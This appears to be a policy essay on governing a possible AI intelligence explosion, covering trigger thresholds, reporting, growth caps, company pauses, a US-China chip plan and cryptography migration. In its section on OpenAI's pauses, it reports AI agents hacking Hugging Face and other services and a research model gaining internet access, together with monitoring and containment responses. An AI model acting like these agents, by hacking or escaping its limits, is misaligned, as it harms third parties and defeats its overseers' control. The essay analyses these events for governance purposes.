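After the stock market crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted "circuit breakers", rules that stop trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020. Regulators and exchanges had agreed on them years earlier, so nobody had to debate during the panic whether a halt was wise.

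A similar rule for AI would need a measurement, a threshold, somebody to certify that a company had crossed it, an automatic consequence and a way to lift that consequence. The European AI Act has a simple version of such a rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Training calculations are fairly easy to count, but as software becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold can perform as well as one that was above it a few years earlier.

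The threshold also has to be well below the dangerous level, because AI keeps improving while the response gets under way:

threshold = dangerous level / 2^(R/D)

METR's time horizon, a measure of AI ability, has doubled about every 4.7 months since GPT-4. At that pace, ability would double twice during a response that takes 9.4 months, so the response would have to start when ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. If ability doubled twice as fast, the response would have to start at a sixteenth. A trigger designed for gradual progress could therefore fail in an explosion, unless officials had already shortened the response by drafting the orders, hiring the inspectors and rehearsing.

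OpenAI already has its own trigger, a "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that its Astra model might have reached that level. It then extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with software tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But OpenAI controls the threshold, the testing and the response, and can change any of them.

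Companies may also adapt to a legal threshold, perhaps by splitting one large research system into several smaller ones. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that, where people are likely to get around a rule, regulators prepare to cope with the harm as well as try to prevent it.

Chan and colleagues want governments to keep emergency plans ready for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI systems, and to test the plans' assumptions in war games. A useful plan would specify who can order a data centre to stop a particular computing job, what evidence that person needs, and who decides if that person can't be reached.

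### What companies would have to report

A legal requirement triggered by a measurement does little if nobody outside the company can take that measurement. Companies use new AI systems for their own research before releasing them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation*, find that American and European rules often leave unclear whether they cover this internal use. They also find that the rules rely on one-time assessments of systems that keep changing, and that regulators know far less about these systems than the companies do.

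Chan and colleagues propose that companies send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Companies would disclose how much AI contributes to their research, how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how much training runs and experiments delay progress. They would also explain how they decide to give AI research systems a wider role, and report incidents involving those systems. The strictest requirements would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Independent inspectors might work inside these companies, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power stations.

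The reports would have to be frequent. Anthropic's figure for the share of research work that AI completes largely by itself rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Suppose the share followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, and a law took effect when it reached 10 per cent. With reports every three months, regulators would have seen about 8 per cent in June and about 42 per cent in September. With monthly reports, they would have seen that it had passed the threshold in July, at about 15 per cent.

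### Could anyone tell that an explosion had begun?

Even accurate reports could not show whether AI progress was heading for infinity by a definite date, which is the most extreme kind of explosion Ord studies. If AI of ability A improves at a rate f(A), the time it needs to climb from its present level A₀ without limit is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The explosion happens if this total time is finite. Any stretch of growth that researchers have measured adds only a finite amount of time, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on growth that nobody has observed. Progress could stall after a rapid period or accelerate after a disappointing one.

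Near the borderline, tiny differences in the growth rate also determine whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time. It does at a rate of A × (log A)², but not at A × log A. Measurements of AI ability are far too rough to distinguish the two. Ord suggests making leading companies report their generation times, meaning how long each round of improvement takes, especially for a model's main training and for the later stage in which it practises on tasks with checkable answers. If a round that used to take three months took one month, that would be a warning even if test scores looked ordinary.

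A regulator could set a trigger based on the speed of research, for example when a company makes a year's progress at the 2025 rate within three months. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether the growth curve ends in infinity, because a tenfold increase in the pace of research would be dangerous either way. Choosing how to measure progress would still be hard. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to say when one has started.

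### Limits on the speed of progress

Ord lists a cap on how much AI ability may increase in a given period as one option, and so do Chan and colleagues. Regulators could set the cap slightly above the normal pace, so that it would rarely delay anyone but would hold companies back as soon as progress exploded. For example, if time horizons normally doubled every 4.7 months, regulators could let companies double the time horizon of the systems they use for research once every four months. Since a company can't be sure how capable a system is until it has trained it, the cap would work better as a limit on use than on training. A company that trained a system above the limit would have to leave it idle until the limit rose far enough.

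Tadepalli would put the limit on efficiency because, in his model, it is the weaker of the two requirements for an explosion. If the efficiency returns fell by about 6 per cent, from his central estimate of 1.07 to the threshold of 1, an explosion would be ruled out. The capability returns would have to fall by about 71 per cent to rule it out.

The 6 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks. Tadepalli's 95 per cent range for the efficiency returns runs from 0.45, at which no cap would be needed, to 2.52, at which the cut would have to be 60 per cent. His model also leaves out AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to research, and he calls the analysis considerably more speculative than is usual in economics.

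Enforcement would also be difficult, because an efficiency gain may be a few lines of code, which a company can hide far more easily than a warehouse of chips. A successful cap would keep AI more expensive for everyone who uses it, but it would have a second benefit. Falling costs bring dangerous capabilities within reach of criminals, so slower efficiency gains would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer.

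### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company used the time to strengthen the isolation of its research computers and expand its monitoring. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that the higher security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring increases the computing power used by the activities it covers by an estimated 20 per cent.

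In the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. During the pause, the company also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

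A leading company can evidently stop within days and make good use of the time. But the September incident came only about a month after OpenAI announced its first round of repairs, so two weeks was not enough to fix the problem. A company can repair specific faults during a pause this short, but the pause barely changes when very advanced AI arrives and gives legislatures almost no extra time.

A longer pause would be easier to sustain if competitors joined it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman raised that possibility at a staff meeting in September, though agreement looked difficult. The month before, Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The moratorium on recombinant DNA also began with a small number of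 leading laboratories, but they had no paying customers to lose.

### A plan to gain ten years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a much longer delay. Its "Plan A", released in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

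In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains how it would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of all chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

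Both countries would then raise the permitted level of AI ability together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the greatest human experts, and use those systems in heavily guarded data centres to work on making more powerful AI trustworthy.

The plan limits the delay because the agreement would become less reliable over time. Arms treaties often collapse, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and software would also let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. The group calculates that if one side had secretly kept the missing 1.5 per cent of chips, that side could reach its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade.

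Plan A avoids one mistake of the Baruch Plan, because neither country has to reveal its work or disarm before the other. It may also suit China, which is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. But inspection would still expose secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a complete halt until superintelligence can be developed safely, and lists such leaks and the loss of the American lead among the proposal's drawbacks.

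One reader of Plan A objected that controls on data centres would fail if researchers found a far more efficient way for AI to learn, and wanted to restrict publication of such ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to it if the harm could be limited. Another reader preferred to restrict the chip supply severely and let software progress continue more slowly, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

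*A short summary of AI 2040* lists seven ways the plan could fail, beginning with the collapse of the initial treaty. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo himself gave a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like the plan happens, and about a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it does. On those figures, the chance that it happens and avoids catastrophe is roughly 4 to 17 per cent.

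### The price of slowing down

Slowing AI down would delay new medicines. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose very advanced AI would allow doctors to prevent one death in ten, so that each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, which would justify a delay of about 13 years. Lowering it by only a tenth of a point would justify about 16 months. The inputs are invented and the calculation ignores future generations, but it shows why the size of the risk and how much a delay would reduce it both matter.

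A country that pauses also loses ground to those that don't. It can stay ahead if the pause is shorter than its lead. If it is six months ahead and stops for two, it is still four months ahead, provided that nobody steals its work. A pause longer than its lead requires an agreement with its rivals or a willingness to fall behind.

An agreement between companies to pause development may be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and a joint pause resembles such an agreement. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption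 for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A pause required by law would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

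That solution gives the government a dangerous power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let it slow every company except one it favours. A published threshold for intervening, applied to every company, leaves less room for favouritism than a general power to halt research. An expiry date and a quick appeal to the courts would reduce the risk further, though appeals take time.

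### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a big enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to calculate, could solve them quickly. In 2016, although nobody had yet built such a machine, the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacements for the security methods that relied on these problems.

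NIST received 82 proposals for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, and researchers spent years trying to break them. One, called SIKE, went unbroken until 2022, when two cryptographers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST issued its first three standards in August 2024, eight years after starting and thirty years after Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break widely used encryption.

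Organisations then had to switch. The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple test of whether they are late, which they are if

x + y > z

Here x is how long their data must stay secret, y is how long the switch will take, and z is the time until somebody can break the old method. x matters because an eavesdropper can record messages today and decipher them later. If medical records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch takes 5, and the attack arrives in 12, the last records sent under the old system lose their protection 3 years too soon.

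Nearly everyone estimated z by tracking progress in quantum computing. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. According to their joint statement, quoted in DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*, the weaknesses had always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods.

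If NIST had begun only then and again taken eight years, the replacements would have been ready in about 2034. Because it had begun in 2016, the remaining job was to switch to them faster. The two companies moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, and other large technology firms, including Apple and Google, joined them in calling for faster adoption, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Many organisations will take longer because they have to find every program and device that uses the old methods, including some that nobody can update remotely, and keep communicating with partners who have not switched. The US government had been aiming to switch most of its own systems by 2035.

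The new standards rely on different mathematics, so they resisted an attack that their designers had not planned for. This was partly luck. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was not one of the standards, but it belongs to the same broad mathematical family as two of them. Being able to replace any method quickly is therefore safer than trusting one permanently. Engineers can also run an old and a new method together, so an attacker must break both.

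The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a good argument for looking for existing flaws, particularly when a replacement is ready, but a weaker one for building ever more capable models, which give more people the means to find such flaws.

### Five days to fix PHP

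In August 2026 an open letter predicted that AI would carry out more frequent and more complicated cyberattacks in the coming months, but said it was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

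A fix can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the hole, and AI makes that comparison faster. Word of the flaws had also leaked early. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, though nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

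Website owners therefore had about five days at most, too little time for a new law, committee or hire to help. Those with automatic updates were probably safe within hours. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Limiting access is a crude defence, but it works against a flaw that nobody yet understands, as long as someone on duty has the authority to do it.

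### Which measures help under either kind of arrival?

| Measure | Gradual arrival | Explosive arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports on AI research | Reveal trends early at modest cost | Possibly the only early sign outsiders get |
| Rules with a measured trigger | Seldom apply, and can be revised | Among the few laws that could act in time |
| Cap on gains per period | Hardly binds if set above the normal pace | Binds when needed, if regulators can measure the gains |
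| Cap on efficiency gains | Raises costs for little benefit | Could prevent an explosion, on one uncertain model |
| Short pauses by one company | Repair particular faults | Gain days or weeks |
| US-China control of chips | Costly, but leaves time to negotiate | Too late unless already in force |
| Replaceable cryptography and fast updates | Useful against ordinary criminals | Useful immediately |

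Reporting, emergency plans and fast software updates are worth having whether the technology arrives gradually or explosively. They cost little compared with what they protect, and they help against hackers and system failures even if an intelligence explosion never happens. Trigger rules are nearly as good, provided their thresholds leave enough time to respond and legislators revise them as measurements improve.

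An efficiency cap or a treaty is harder to justify in advance, because either would impose heavy costs if AI turned out to progress slowly. But governments can prepare for both without committing to either. The clearest example is funding equipment for inspecting data centres. A government that did this now would waste a research budget if it never signed a treaty. If it waited until an explosion had begun, it would need another year or two before it could check compliance with any agreement.
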